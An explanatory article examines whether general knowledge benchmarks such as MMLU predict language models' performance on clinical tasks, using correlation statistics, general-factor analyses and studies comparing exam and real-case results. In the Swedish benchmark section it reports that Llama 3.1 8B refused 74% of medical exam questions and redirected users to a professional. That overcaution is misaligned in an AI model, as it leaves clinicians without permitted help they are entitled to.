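# Do general knowledge benchmarks such as MMLU predict how well language models perform on specialist clinical tasks?

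## What the benchmarks measure and what prediction means

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, with a scoring rule, that researchers use to compare artificial intelligence systems. A general knowledge benchmark covers many school, university and professional subjects, usually in multiple-choice form. The best known is Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU). Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have quoted MMLU scores for years as a sign of general ability. Hospitals are now considering the same models for clinical tasks: diagnosis, treatment planning, reading patient records, and triage (deciding how urgent a case is and what level of care it needs).

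Suppose a psychiatry or cardiology department is choosing a model and the supplier quotes an MMLU score of 90%. What the department can infer about its own work depends partly on what the test contains and partly on what the department means by "predict". *What Does Neuro Mean to Cardio?* (Yan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) points out that specialised hospitals often care about one or a few specialties. MMLU covers 57 subjects, which makes it far broader than any one specialty.

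### What is in MMLU

*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU, a test meant to last, because language models had caught up with people on the two standard language tests of the time within about a year of each one's release. Students collected its 15,908 questions by hand from free online sources, including practice questions for the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE), which American doctors take to get a licence. The subjects range from elementary mathematics and US history to professional-level law and medicine. Every question has four options, so random guessing scores 25%.

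An MMLU prompt names the subject, shows up to five solved questions, adds the new question and ends with the word "Answer:". The tester then compares the probabilities that the model assigns to the letters A, B, C and D, and counts the most likely letter as the model's choice. The score is the percentage of questions answered correctly. Many testers now let the model reason in writing first, but they still mark only the letter. The wording of the prompt also affects the score. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *MMLU-Pro*, tried 24 prompt styles and found that MMLU scores varied by 4 to 5 percentage points, at a time when most of the leading models were within about a point of each other.

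Hendrycks and colleagues gave MMLU to online workers with no special training, who got 34.5% right, and estimated that experts would get 89.8%. The expert figure is rough because it combines the scores of exam-takers at the 95th percentile (about 87% for the USMLE) with educated guesses for exams where the researchers didn't have that score.

Medical researchers usually single out six of the 57 subjects as the medical part of MMLU:

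| Subject | Examples of what it covers | Test questions | Flawed questions per 100 checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anatomy | nervous system, circulation | 135 | 1 |
| Clinical knowledge | spot diagnosis, joints, abdominal examination | 265 | 1 |
| College biology | cell structure, molecular biology, ecology | 144 | 2 |
| College medicine | introductory biochemistry, sociology | 173 | 4 |
| Medical genetics | genes and cancer, chromosome disorders | 100 | 0 |
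| Professional medicine | diagnosis, drug treatment, prevention | 272 | 1 |

These six subjects contain 1,089 of the 14,042 test questions, a little under 8%. Professional law alone has 1,534. If a model became ten percentage points worse in all six medical subjects and didn't change elsewhere, its overall score would fall by less than one point, assuming every question counts equally. Even the professional medicine questions can differ from the decisions a doctor makes. Hendrycks and colleagues print one that mainly tests anatomy, in which a man has low blood calcium after thyroid surgery and the model must pick which of four blood vessels was damaged.

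The last column of the table comes from *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema, Leang and colleagues, 2024), for which 14 experts rechecked 100 questions from every subject. An estimated 6.49% of all MMLU questions contain an error: unclear wording, garbled options, no right answer, several right answers, or a wrong answer in the key. Virology, which is not among the usual six medical subjects, is by far the worst, with 57 flawed questions in the 100 and a wrong key for 33 of them. Llama 3.1 405B rose from 16th place to first in virology when only the sound questions were counted. The six medical subjects are fairly clean by comparison, so labelling errors give a department little reason to distrust that part of MMLU in particular.

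Flawed questions matter more at the top of the overall scale. GPT-3, the strongest GPT model in the original paper, scored 43.9% in 2020. GPT-4 reached 86.4% in March 2023, and by 2025 the best models had passed 90%, according to *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), which introduced a harder successor. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that frontier models, the most capable ones available at a given date, score at or above the human baseline. Because roughly one question in fifteen is flawed, those models have almost no room left to improve. Researchers call this saturation, meaning that the test no longer separates the best models from the nearly best.

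### The other exams

Few studies set MMLU itself against clinical work. Most use some other exam, and a result for one exam need not hold for another.

MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU that Wang and colleagues made in 2024. It has 12,032 questions in 14 fields, including health, and each question has up to ten options. The team removed questions that more than half of a panel of eight small models could answer, and added science problems that take several steps. Models scored 16 to 33 points lower than on MMLU, and the gap between GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo widened from one point to nine. The gaps between top models have since mostly closed. Stanford HAI reports that by early 2026 the top 15 models all scored 87% or higher, with Gemini 3.1 Pro highest at 91.2%.

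MedQA is a multiple-choice benchmark of medical exam questions. Jin, Pan and colleagues (2020), in *What Disease does this Patient Have?*, took its 12,723 English questions from professional board exams, and the best method they tried got 36.7% right. In April 2026 the model o1 led the leaderboard in Vals AI's *MedQA* (2026) with 96.52%, and the company has stopped running the test on new models because so many score about the same. Vals AI modified the benchmark by sampling 2,000 questions and adding copies with racial stereotypes about the patient inserted. *MedMCQA* (2022) is larger, with about 194,000 questions from Indian medical entrance exams across 21 subjects.

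GPQA-Diamond has 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, and none in clinical medicine. Its makers selected them from a set of 448 because two experts had answered each one correctly while most of the skilled non-experts had got it wrong. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that, on the full set, non-experts with free use of the web scored 34%, and people with or working towards a doctorate in the field scored 65%. Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 multiple-choice and short-answer questions in dozens of subjects, all at the limit of specialist knowledge. Frontier models' scores on it rose by 30 percentage points in one year, according to Stanford HAI.

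Medical exams leave out the law and history questions in MMLU, but a single specialty can still be a small part of them. Yan and colleagues sorted questions from MedQA and MedMCQA by specialty and kept the 15 specialties with the best coverage. Of the 24,306 questions in their training set, 3,000 concern cardiology and 656 concern psychiatry. Psychiatry would therefore count for less than 3% of an average score over such a collection.

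### The same illness in an exam and in a clinic

Diabetic ketoacidosis is a dangerous complication of diabetes in which a lack of insulin lets acids called ketones build up in the blood. The exam question and clinical task below are invented.

| | Exam-style question | Clinical task |
|---|---|---|
| What the model receives | A 24-year-old woman with type 1 diabetes has vomiting and deep, rapid breathing. Blood glucose is 480 mg/dL, arterial pH 7.12 and potassium 2.9 mmol/L. Ketones are strongly positive. Intravenous saline is running. What should she receive next? (A) Insulin (B) Potassium (C) Sodium bicarbonate (D) Antibiotics | A message to a diabetes clinic at 9.40 pm: "Stomach bug since last night, can't keep anything down. Not eating so I've left off my insulin. Sugar is 230, which isn't bad for me. OK to wait for my appointment Thursday?" The patient's record runs to 40 pages. A letter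 on page 31 shows that another clinic has added empagliflozin. |
| What it must produce | One letter | A decision on urgency and a reply to the patient |
| A good answer | B | Go to the emergency department tonight, and do not stop insulin |

The answer to the exam question depends on one rule. Insulin lowers potassium, so doctors correct a low potassium level before starting insulin. Whoever wrote the question has already gathered the facts, left out the irrelevant ones and listed the right answer among the options.

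In the clinical task, nobody has mentioned ketoacidosis. The patient thinks it is a stomach bug and finds the glucose reading reassuring. Empagliflozin, a diabetes drug, can cause ketoacidosis while glucose stays close to normal, so the reading is falsely reassuring, and the fact that reveals the problem is on page 31. The model must connect these facts without being prompted to, then write advice that a sick person will act on at ten at night. The exam question and the clinical task require some of the same knowledge, and a model that knew nothing about ketoacidosis would probably fail at both. But a model could answer the exam question correctly and still tell the patient that it is fine to wait until Thursday.

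*Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Ren, Fan and colleagues, 2026) notes that exam-style questions often leave out essential clinical context, and reports a pronounced gap between models' exam scores and their accuracy on decisions taken from real hospital data. Exams and clinical tasks are also marked differently. A program can check a multiple-choice answer, but a clinician or another language model has to judge a reply to a patient. Judges disagree, so the clinical scores that benchmarks are supposed to predict also contain errors.

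### Three meanings of "predict"

People who ask whether MMLU predicts clinical performance may have any of three claims in mind, and they need different evidence.

The weakest claim is that if one model beats another on MMLU, it will also beat it at the clinical task. This is enough for a department that has already decided to use a language model and wants a shortlist. Researchers can test the claim by running a set of models on both and comparing the rankings.

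A claim about level goes further and predicts a score, such as "a model with 88% on MMLU will triage about 75% of our cases correctly, give or take five points". Making such a claim requires running a good number of models on both tests and working out how the two scores are related. The result holds only for that task, marked in that way. A score of 90% on MMLU does not mean that the model will handle 90% of patients correctly.

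Hospitals care most about the claim that the model is good enough to use. To judge that, a department needs a standard from outside the benchmark, based on how well its staff do now, which mistakes it can tolerate and who will check the output. Even if the benchmark perfectly predicted that the model would recognise 92% of urgent messages, whether that rate was acceptable would depend a great deal on whether a nurse also read every message. Exams play a different part in licensing doctors, because a doctor who passes has also spent years treating patients under supervision, which a language model with the same mark has not.

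Evidence that models with higher MMLU scores tend to be better at triage supports the claim that MMLU predicts how models rank on that task. Suppliers and buyers can easily mistake it for evidence that the best model is safe.

### Correlation

Most of the published evidence takes the form of a correlation coefficient, a number between −1 and 1. Two kinds matter here. The linear correlation, or Pearson's r, measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line. The rank correlation, or Spearman's rho, measures how closely two tests agree on the order of the models and ignores the size of the gaps. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no relation of that kind, and −1 means that one set of scores runs exactly opposite to the other. Here are five invented models:

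| Model | MMLU score (%) | Triage score (%) | Rank on MMLU | Rank on triage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 48 | 5 | 5 |
| B | 75 | 66 | 4 | 2 |
| C | 80 | 52 | 3 | 4 |
| D | 85 | 70 | 2 | 1 |
| E | 90 | 64 | 1 | 3 |

The average is 80 on MMLU and 60 on triage. To get Pearson's r, take each model's distance from the two averages and multiply them. Model A is 10 below on MMLU and 12 below on triage, which gives 120; model B is 5 below and 6 above, which gives −30. Over all five models the products add up to 180. Dividing by a measure of the total spread puts the result on the scale from −1 to 1:

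r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²] = 180 / √(250 × 360) = 0.6

Spearman's rho uses only the last two columns. The differences between the ranks are 0, 2, 1, 1 and 2, their squares sum to 10, and with n = 5 models

rho = 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)] = 1 − 60/120 = 0.5

An r of 0.6 would be strong in many fields. Squaring it gives 0.36, which means that a straight line fitted to the MMLU scores accounts for 36% of the variation in triage scores. Statisticians call this share the variance explained, though the term does not mean that MMLU scores cause triage scores. In the table, the best-fitting line predicts 56.4% for model B, which scores 66%, and 67.2% for model E, which scores 64%. Guessing the average of 60% for every model would typically miss by about 8.5 points, and using the line reduces that error to about 6.8 points.

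A buyer choosing between two models may find it more natural to count pairs. The five models make ten pairs, and in seven of them the model with the higher MMLU score is also better at triage. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve, r = 0.6 generally implies a similar rate of roughly 70%, compared with 50% by chance. In this example, the model with the highest MMLU score would be the wrong choice, since B and D are both better at triage.

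Small samples make these correlations less certain. With only five models, the usual 95% confidence interval around an r of 0.6 runs from −0.60 to 0.97, so the data would fit a strong positive relationship, none, or a moderately negative one. Correlations are also lower when chance accounts for much of the variation in a test's scores (low reliability) or when a study compares only models with similar scores (range restriction).

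Neither coefficient depends on how high the triage scores are overall. If every score in the table were 30 points lower, r would still be 0.6 and rho would still be 0.5, but the best model would get only 40% of cases right. Even a correlation of 1 would not show whether any of the five models was fit to use.

Real rankings can disagree more than the invented ones. In *Medmarks*, Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) ran 61 models on medical tasks with checkable answers, including MedQA, and then ran twelve of them on open-ended medical tasks graded by other language models. Gemini 3 Pro Preview came first on the checkable tasks but eighth of the twelve on the open-ended ones. Eight of the twelve had also finished in the top twelve on the checkable tasks, and for those eight the published results give a rho of about −0.14 between the two rankings. Including the four weaker models raises it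 to around 0.5. Neither set of tasks is MMLU, and eight models are very few, but the ranking on checkable tasks would not have helped a hospital choose among those eight for open-ended work.

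## The case that broad scores are a good guide

A language model that does well on law questions usually does well on history, arithmetic and anatomy too. People who trust broad scores infer from this pattern that one general ability drives most test results, that a test as wide as MMLU measures it well, and that diagnosis and triage depend on it, as other difficult work does. If they are right, it hardly matters that medicine makes up less than 8% of MMLU, because the other questions also help predict how the model will do in cardiology.

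Some of the best evidence that broad scores are a good guide comes from MMLU itself. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, collected scores for 591 models from Hugging Face, a public site for sharing language models. They combined four MMLU subjects into a health score (medical genetics, clinical knowledge, human ageing and human sexuality) and three others into an ethics score (international law, business ethics and philosophy). The two scores correlated at 0.98, so ranking the models by ethics score would have put them in nearly the same order as ranking them by health score. The health score also correlated at 0.94 and 0.95 with two history tests, and less closely, at 0.59 to 0.86, with tests of mathematics.

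### How researchers extract a general factor

A general factor is a single underlying ability that statistically accounts for much of a model's results on many tests. The idea comes from psychology. In 1904, Charles Spearman noticed that people's scores on very different mental tests all correlate positively, and he proposed one "general intelligence" to explain it (Krakauer, 2026, *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*).

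To look for the same thing in language models, researchers start from a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. They rescale every column to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so that benchmarks with widely spread scores don't dominate. They then use principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from model to model, called the first component. If all the weights are positive and of similar size, the first component is close to a plain average of the benchmarks, and researchers read it as general ability.

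The MMLU and triage scores of the five invented models, A to E, correlated at 0.6. When there are only two tests and they are positively correlated, their weights are always equal, so each model's general score is the sum of its two rescaled scores divided by √2.

| Model | MMLU, rescaled | Triage, rescaled | General score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1.41 | −1.41 | −2.00 |
| B | −0.71 | 0.71 | 0.00 |
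| C | 0.00 | −0.94 | −0.67 |
| D | 0.71 | 1.18 | 1.33 |
| E | 1.41 | 0.47 | 1.33 |

The two rescaled columns each have a variance of 1, so the total variance is 2. The general scores have a variance of 1.6, so the first component explains 80% of the total.

That sounds like a lot for a correlation of 0.6, and the arithmetic shows why a reader should be careful with such percentages. If k tests all correlate with one another at r, the first component explains

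share = [1 + (k − 1)r] / k

With two tests, the first component's share of the variation can't fall below 50%, even if the tests are uncorrelated. With five tests at r = 0.6 it is 68%, and with ten it is 64%. To avoid overinterpreting a large first component, researchers often run a parallel analysis, in which they repeat the procedure on random data of the same shape and keep only components larger than chance produces. Some instead use factor analysis, which sets aside the variation unique to each test and usually gives a lower percentage.

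### How much one factor explains

Ilić and Gignac used factor analysis on language models' scores on 12 tests, nine of them built from MMLU subjects. Every pair of tests correlated positively, at 0.73 on average, and the general factor explained 65.6% of the variance. In people, the average correlation is usually 0.45 to 0.50, and the general factor explains 40 to 50% of the variance. Test length explains part of the difference. Models don't tire as people do, so they can take tests with hundreds or thousands of questions, where chance has little effect on the score. Among the six shortest tests, the average correlation was 0.63.

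In four analyses, a single component or factor explained about half or more of the variance in language models' benchmark scores. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, ran a principal component analysis on 77 models and eight benchmarks, including MMLU. The first component explained nearly 80% of the variance, and the first three together explained about 97%. The second component weighted mathematics and coding most heavily, and the third programming. In 2026, *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* reported that a single factor explained 75% of the variance among 156 models. Krakauer found the highest share, 90%, but used only 19 models and five benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reported the lowest, about half, using a broader set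 of benchmarks that includes advanced mathematics, software engineering and games.

| Analysis | Models | Benchmarks | Share explained by one dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 65.6% |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 8 | nearly 80% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| Epoch AI | those with at least 8 scores | published since 2023 | about half |

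The percentages aren't strictly comparable, because the methods and the number of benchmarks differ, but one dimension dominates in all five analyses. MMLU also seems to be a good measure of that dimension. In Krakauer's analysis, MMLU had a slightly larger weight than any other benchmark in the first component and almost no weight in the second. The published weights imply a correlation of about 0.98 between MMLU scores and the general score, though MMLU is one of the five benchmarks used to compute that score.

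Ruan and colleagues' most useful result for a hospital is a forecast of how well models would do as agents, carrying out tasks over many steps. They fitted a curve relating simple benchmark scores to agent scores, using only models weaker than GPT-3.5, and it accurately predicted GPT-4's agent score. So scores on short questions can predict performance on long, open tasks, and the case for MMLU depends on the same being true in medicine. But the forecast relied heavily on programming ability, which MMLU doesn't test in any depth. A hospital using MMLU alone would therefore have less information than Ruan and colleagues had.

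### What lies behind the factor

A dominant first component shows that scores rise and fall together, but not why. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the factor largely reflects model size. Models with more parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, tend to do better at everything. When Kearns used a statistical model to account for size before estimating abilities, the single dominant factor disappeared. Comparing models from different years also raises correlations, because almost any test will put a 2019 model below a 2025 one. Epoch AI's *benchmark correlations* reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, and warns that a wide range of release dates pushes such figures up.

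Someone who only wants to rank models can accept all of this and still use MMLU. If size improves both MMLU scores and triage, then MMLU scores will predict triage performance. The explanation matters when a department compares models of similar size and age, because much of the variation that produced the correlation is then missing.

Epoch AI offers two explanations for why models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. In a "deep" world, models have one underlying ability, and a developer who raises it improves the model at everything. In a "contingent" world, abilities are separate, but developers improve all of them at once because customers want them all. Benchmark tables would look much the same in both worlds. Epoch AI sees a little evidence for the contingent world in a small second component of the scores, which separates models that are good at agent tasks but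 weaker at vision and advanced mathematics from models with the opposite profile. This component is called "Claudiness" because the five models at the agent end were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. In a contingent world, a high MMLU score would be weak evidence of how well a model would do on a clinical task that no developer had worked on, such as triage by one hospital's own protocol.

The factor may also be weakening. Krakauer split the models by release date and repeated the analysis on four benchmarks. The first component's share was 92% for models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% for the next six months, and 64% for models released from September 2024, when developers began training models to reason at length before answering. The last figure comes from four models, far too few to establish a decline.

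These analyses support the claim that a broad score predicts other test scores. None of the benchmarks named in them is a clinical task, so extending the claim to medicine requires medical evidence.

### The Swedish doctors' exam

*Swedish Medical LLM Benchmark* (Moëll, Farestam and Beskow, 2025) compares MMLU directly with a medical exam that is not part of it. The study compiled 2,665 questions in Swedish and tested 18 models, though not every model took every part.

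| Part | Questions | Possible answers | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research questions translated from English | 1,000 | yes, no or maybe | 56.8% (Llama 3.1 70B) |
| Doctors' exam | 535 | five options | 87.7% (o3) |
| Emergency medicine cases | 464 | four options | 94.8% (o3) |
| General medicine cases | 666 | four options | 97.0% (o3) |

The doctors' exam uses questions from real clinical exams in Sweden, leaving out those with images. The questions average 230 words, and the pass mark is 60%. All models got the same simple prompt, which told them they were an excellent doctor sitting an exam and should reply only with one of the options. Moëll and colleagues report that one version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed all 26 of the original exams, while GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo each failed one.

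Scores on the doctors' exam correlated with MMLU scores at r = 0.87 and rho = 0.99. The study's scatter plot shows 11 models, which is consistent with the published p-value of 0.0004. A linear correlation this strong would be very unlikely if the two tests were unrelated, but 11 models are too few to estimate its strength very precisely.

The usual way to find the margin of error is Fisher's transformation. Near 1, the possible errors in r are lopsided, because r has little room to rise and a lot of room to fall. Fisher's formula stretches the scale so that the errors become roughly symmetrical:

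z = ½ ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)] = ½ ln(1.87 / 0.13) = 1.333

On this scale the standard error depends only on the number of models n, and is 1/√(n − 3) = 1/√8 = 0.354. The 95% interval for z is 1.333 ± 1.96 × 0.354, or 0.640 to 2.026, which converts back to an r between 0.56 and 0.97. MMLU could therefore account for anything from about a third to more than nine-tenths of the variation in exam scores (r²).

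Even this interval is probably too narrow. The formula assumes that the models are independent, but the 11 include four Llama models, three from the GPT-4 family and two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

With 11 models, a rank correlation of 0.99 is about what one would get if the two rankings differed only by one swapped pair of neighbours. The linear correlation is lower, at 0.87, probably largely because of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta that scored only 6.36% on the doctors' exam. It refused to answer 74% of the questions and told the user to see a medical professional. A rank correlation of 0.99 leaves no room for any model to be far out of place, so Llama 3.1 8B must also have been last or next to last on MMLU. Its extreme score therefore lowers the linear correlation but has little or no effect on the rank correlation.

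Refusals explain only part of that score. On the questions it did not refuse, the model was right about a quarter of the time, hardly better than the one in five expected from guessing. Strict marking may have contributed, because Moëll and colleagues accepted only an exact copy of the chosen option and marked an answer wrong if it left out the "a)" in front. They reasoned that an unexpected format could confuse staff in an emergency. A department may well care about refusals and formatting, but these are not medical knowledge, and an MMLU score obtained by comparing the probabilities of four letters would not reveal problems with either.

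Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash is a more awkward exception. Moëll and colleagues list it as fourth on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on people's votes between pairs of answers, but it came 11th of the 12 models that completed all four parts of the Swedish benchmark. It failed the doctors' exam with 52%, and the researchers don't establish why. It scored 66% on most of the same exam when it could look up medical texts, but the researchers had chosen those texts knowing the questions.

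This exception did not affect the correlation of 0.87, because Moëll and colleagues found no MMLU score for Gemini 2.5 Flash and left it out. The model ranked tenth of twelve on the doctors' exam. If it had ranked fourth of those twelve on MMLU, including it would have lowered rho from 0.99 to about 0.85. That is still a strong correlation, but a hospital that had picked this model for its general reputation would have chosen badly.

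Results for the other three parts are mixed. For the 12 models that took every part, the published scores give a rho of about 0.9 between the doctors' exam and each set of clinical cases. But across the 14 models that took both the exam and the translated research questions, rho is about −0.37, so models that did better on the exam tended to do worse on the research questions. Moëll and colleagues rightly call this the least reliable of their tests. The right answer is "yes" to 552 of the 1,000 questions, so a program that always said yes would have beaten all but two of the 16 models tested. The negative correlation reflects those questions more than it reflects medicine, but it shows that general ability does not predict scores on every test labelled medical.

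### Training on one specialty and testing on another

A department could accept that MMLU predicts a general medical exam and still doubt that it predicts cardiology. If each specialty were a separate body of knowledge that a model had to learn on its own, a broad score would miss a lot. Yan and colleagues tested something close to this with S-MedQA, their collection of exam questions sorted into 15 specialties. They took eight fairly small open models and fine-tuned them, meaning that they gave each model some further training, on questions from one specialty at a time. They did this for six specialties and then tested every version on all six. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B:

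| Test specialty | Before training (%) | Trained on the same specialty (%) | Best result from another specialty (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiology | 64.0 | 69.3 | 69.9 (neurology) |
| Gastroenterology | 67.5 | 73.3 | 76.5 (cardiology) |
| Infectious diseases | 65.3 | 69.5 | 73.5 (cardiology) |
| Neurology | 66.8 | 76.9 | 76.2 (cardiology) |
| Obstetrics and gynaecology | 65.0 | 68.7 | 70.5 (cardiology) |
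| Paediatrics | 64.5 | 70.2 | 71.7 (neurology) |

In Yan and colleagues' results, training on the matching specialty was no better on average than training on a different one (71.3% versus 71.6%). They write that no specialty did best after training on its own questions, but their figures show one exception, neurology.

Yan and colleagues suggest that the training mostly shifted the models from general text towards medical text, and so helped them use knowledge they already had. In support, they found that training on any one specialty made the model assign higher probabilities to the clinical terms of all six. Training on social science questions from MMLU did not have the same effect. Shared vocabulary is not an obvious explanation, because a specialty's training questions covered, on average, 63% of the specialist terms in its own test but only 33% of those in another specialty's test.

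This fits the idea of a general ability, since specialties behave more like parts of one subject than like separate subjects. However, the individual comparisons are weak because each test had only 74 to 102 different questions. The margin of error on a single score is about ten percentage points either way, so most of the gaps between the last two columns could be due to chance. The pattern mostly held when the team gave every specialty the same number of training questions. But the experiment measures what a model gains from training, and doesn't show whether a model that beats another in general will also beat it in cardiology, which is what a hospital wants to know. That would require comparing many models within each specialty.

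### One exam predicting another

The obvious objection to all this medical evidence is that it comes from exams. MMLU and the Swedish doctors' exam are both multiple-choice, so scores on them may correlate partly because both reward skill at choosing between options. Even the emergency cases are multiple-choice. In one, an eight-year-old has had stomach pain for days, with fever, vomiting and tenderness on the lower right side. The model must pick appendicitis from four diagnoses and then ultrasound from four types of scan. As in the exam question on ketoacidosis, the model is given the facts and doesn't have to gather them. Moëll and colleagues warn that success on multiple-choice questions is not the same as clinical readiness.

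Defenders of broad scores can reasonably reply that models ranked in almost the same order on MMLU and the Swedish exam, even though the two differ in language, length, number of options and the medical practice they assume. Exam technique alone would not obviously produce such similar rankings. Clinical work also needs some of the knowledge that exams test, so a very low exam score is a good reason to reject a model.

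The reply makes it plausible that MMLU measures something that doctors need, but it does not give the correlation with clinical work, and that correlation can't be inferred from the exam result. Suppose the doctors' exam correlated at 0.6 with how well models triage real patients. If MMLU predicted triage only by way of whatever it shares with the exam, its own correlation with triage would be 0.87 × 0.6, or about 0.52. Without that assumption, the two correlations only confine the third to a range:

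0.87 × 0.6 ± √[(1 − 0.87²)(1 − 0.6²)] = 0.52 ± 0.39

If MMLU had a correlation of 0.87 with the exam, its correlation with the clinical task could be anywhere from 0.13, which is almost useless for choosing a model, to 0.92, which is higher than the exam's own correlation with the task. The only way to narrow the range is to run the same models on both MMLU and the clinical task.

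## The case that exam scores say little about clinical work

Critics of medical exam benchmarks object that an exam leaves out most of what makes clinical work hard. The ketoacidosis question came with the relevant facts selected and the answer listed among the options, but the patient's message to the clinic did not. Real records are often incomplete or out of date, and two good doctors may write different but acceptable treatment plans for the same patient. A model could therefore raise its exam score by recalling more facts and choosing better between options, without getting better at reading a record or deciding what to do when half of it is missing. On this view, the rank correlation of 0.99 between MMLU and the Swedish doctors' exam shows only that the two exams are alike.

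### Construct validity

Psychologists would ask whether such an exam has construct validity, meaning that it measures what people take it to measure. Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl introduced the idea in 1955. The construct here is clinical ability, which, like intelligence or depression, nobody can observe directly. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a systematic review of 445 articles from leading machine learning and language conferences, warns that a high score on a benchmark with low construct validity may be irrelevant or even misleading.

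The computer scientist Inioluwa Deborah Raji is one of the most persistent critics of medical exam benchmarks, which she wrote about in *NEJM AI* in 2025 with Roxana Daneshjou and Emily Alsentzer. She told Science News, for *Medical AI tools are growing, but are they being tested properly?*, that deciding to deploy a system based on information that doesn't reflect how it will be used "leads to a lot of hubris".

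Raji also co-wrote a position paper that makes the complaint testable. In *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*, Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025) ask what evidence would show that MedQA measures diagnostic reasoning. Its scores should correlate with how accurately the same models diagnose real patients (criterion validity), and its questions should cover the range of work doctors do (content validity). Most validity theorists now treat both as evidence about construct validity.

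### The analogy with doctors

Researchers already test doctors' licensing exams in this way. Alaa and colleagues cite a 1996 study of whether fourth-year medical students' answers to exam questions predicted their later answers to similar questions, and a 2014 study that related USMLE scores to long-term professional success. Only the second kind of study addresses the critics' complaint, because answering similar questions correctly a second time shows that a student retained the knowledge, but not that it helps patients.

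Even if doctors with higher marks give better care, the same exam could be a poor guide to language models. Examiners have refined the USMLE over decades by observing how people perform, and Alaa and colleagues see no compelling reason to assume that it works the same way for models. People who have the knowledge that an exam tests usually also have skills from supervised practice, which a model lacks. The exam questions may also have been in the model's training data.

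However, range restriction probably makes studies of doctors understate how well exam scores predict clinical performance. Only people who pass can treat patients, so studies of practising doctors leave out those with the lowest marks, which lowers the correlation. Studies of language models can include weak ones, because researchers can test a model on clinical tasks without harming anyone, even if it failed the exam.

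### Exam questions matched to real patients

Alaa and colleagues tested their proposal on the records of a large academic medical center. They used MedQA questions whose correct answer was a drug or a diagnosis. For each question, they found ten doctors' notes with the same drug or diagnosis in the assessment and plan, and they tested models on both the question and the real cases. The last column below is calculated from their published figures, on the assumption that every question had the full ten cases.

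| Model | MedQA (%) | Real cases (%) | Real cases when the model got the exam question right (%) | Real cases when it got the question wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PMY MedLlama | 75 | 36 | 45 | 9 |
| GPT-4 | 71 | 28 | 29 | 26 |
| JSL MedLlama | 61 | 37 | 49 | 18 |
| Chimera Llama | 60 | 45 | 48 | 41 |
| Biomerge | 57 | 36 | 49 | 19 |
| Llama 3 | 54 | 48 | 56 | 39 |
| Orpomed | 49 | 24 | 38 | 11 |

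Average accuracy fell from 61% on the MedQA exam to 36% on the real cases. The models' ranking also changed, with Llama 3 second from last on MedQA but first on the real cases. Alaa and colleagues describe the correlation as modest, but the seven pairs of scores give r = −0.06, which is close to zero. GPT-4 often gave no answer on the real cases, so its low score may not reflect a lack of knowledge, but leaving it out raises r only to 0.18.

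This is the most direct evidence for the critics because it tests the same medical knowledge in both settings. It is also very limited, since with only seven models the 95% interval around the correlation of −0.06 runs from −0.78 to 0.73. Alaa and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept and concede that matching patients by the answer to a question may not be the best way to find similar cases.

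The last two columns are more favorable to exams. Alaa and colleagues found little difference between each model's accuracy on real cases after a correct exam answer and its accuracy on all real cases, and concluded that answering the question correctly does not strongly predict success with patients. But the figure for all cases includes the ones that followed a correct answer, which makes the difference look small. On average, models got 45% of real cases right after a correct exam answer and 23% after a wrong one. Part of that gap may only mean that some conditions are easier in both settings, and even after a correct exam answer, models got more than half of the real cases wrong.

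The team also found that MedQA has too many questions about diagnosis and too few about treatment, relative to the decisions in real notes, and that its cases mention far fewer medical concepts than the notes do. Earlier research had found that the irrelevant detail in real records easily distracts language models.

### Lower scores on clinical tasks

Most of the case against exams rests on a simpler observation, which is that models score much lower on clinical tasks. Gong, Bang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Practice Performance Gap in Clinical Large Language Models*, searched four databases up to August 2025 and found 39 medical benchmarks. They classed 21 as tests of knowledge, 15 as tests of practice and three as a mixture. Leading models scored 84 to 90% on knowledge tests in the style of the USMLE and about 45 to 70% on tests of practice:

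- 45.8% on DiagnosisArena, a test of diagnosis
- 60% on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations that OpenAI released in 2025
- 69.7% on MedAgentBench

Scores on safety assessments were only 40 to 50%. Gong and colleagues conclude that exam scores are "insufficient and misleading proxies for clinical readiness".

These ranges come from separate studies that used different models and marking methods, and Gong and colleagues judged them too varied to combine statistically. They cite another study that makes a more direct comparison. Its models had a diagnostic accuracy of 82% when they read a written case summary and 62.7% when the facts came out over several turns of a conversation.

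The best-known gap between exam scores and clinical performance comes from *BRIDGE* (Wu, Gu and colleagues, 2025), which assembled 87 tasks in nine languages from 59 sets of clinical text. Of these tasks, 68 use health records or case reports and 19 use online consultations between patients and doctors. *BRIDGE* tested 95 models on 138,472 items. When the models received instructions but no worked examples, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored highest, at 44.8 out of 100.

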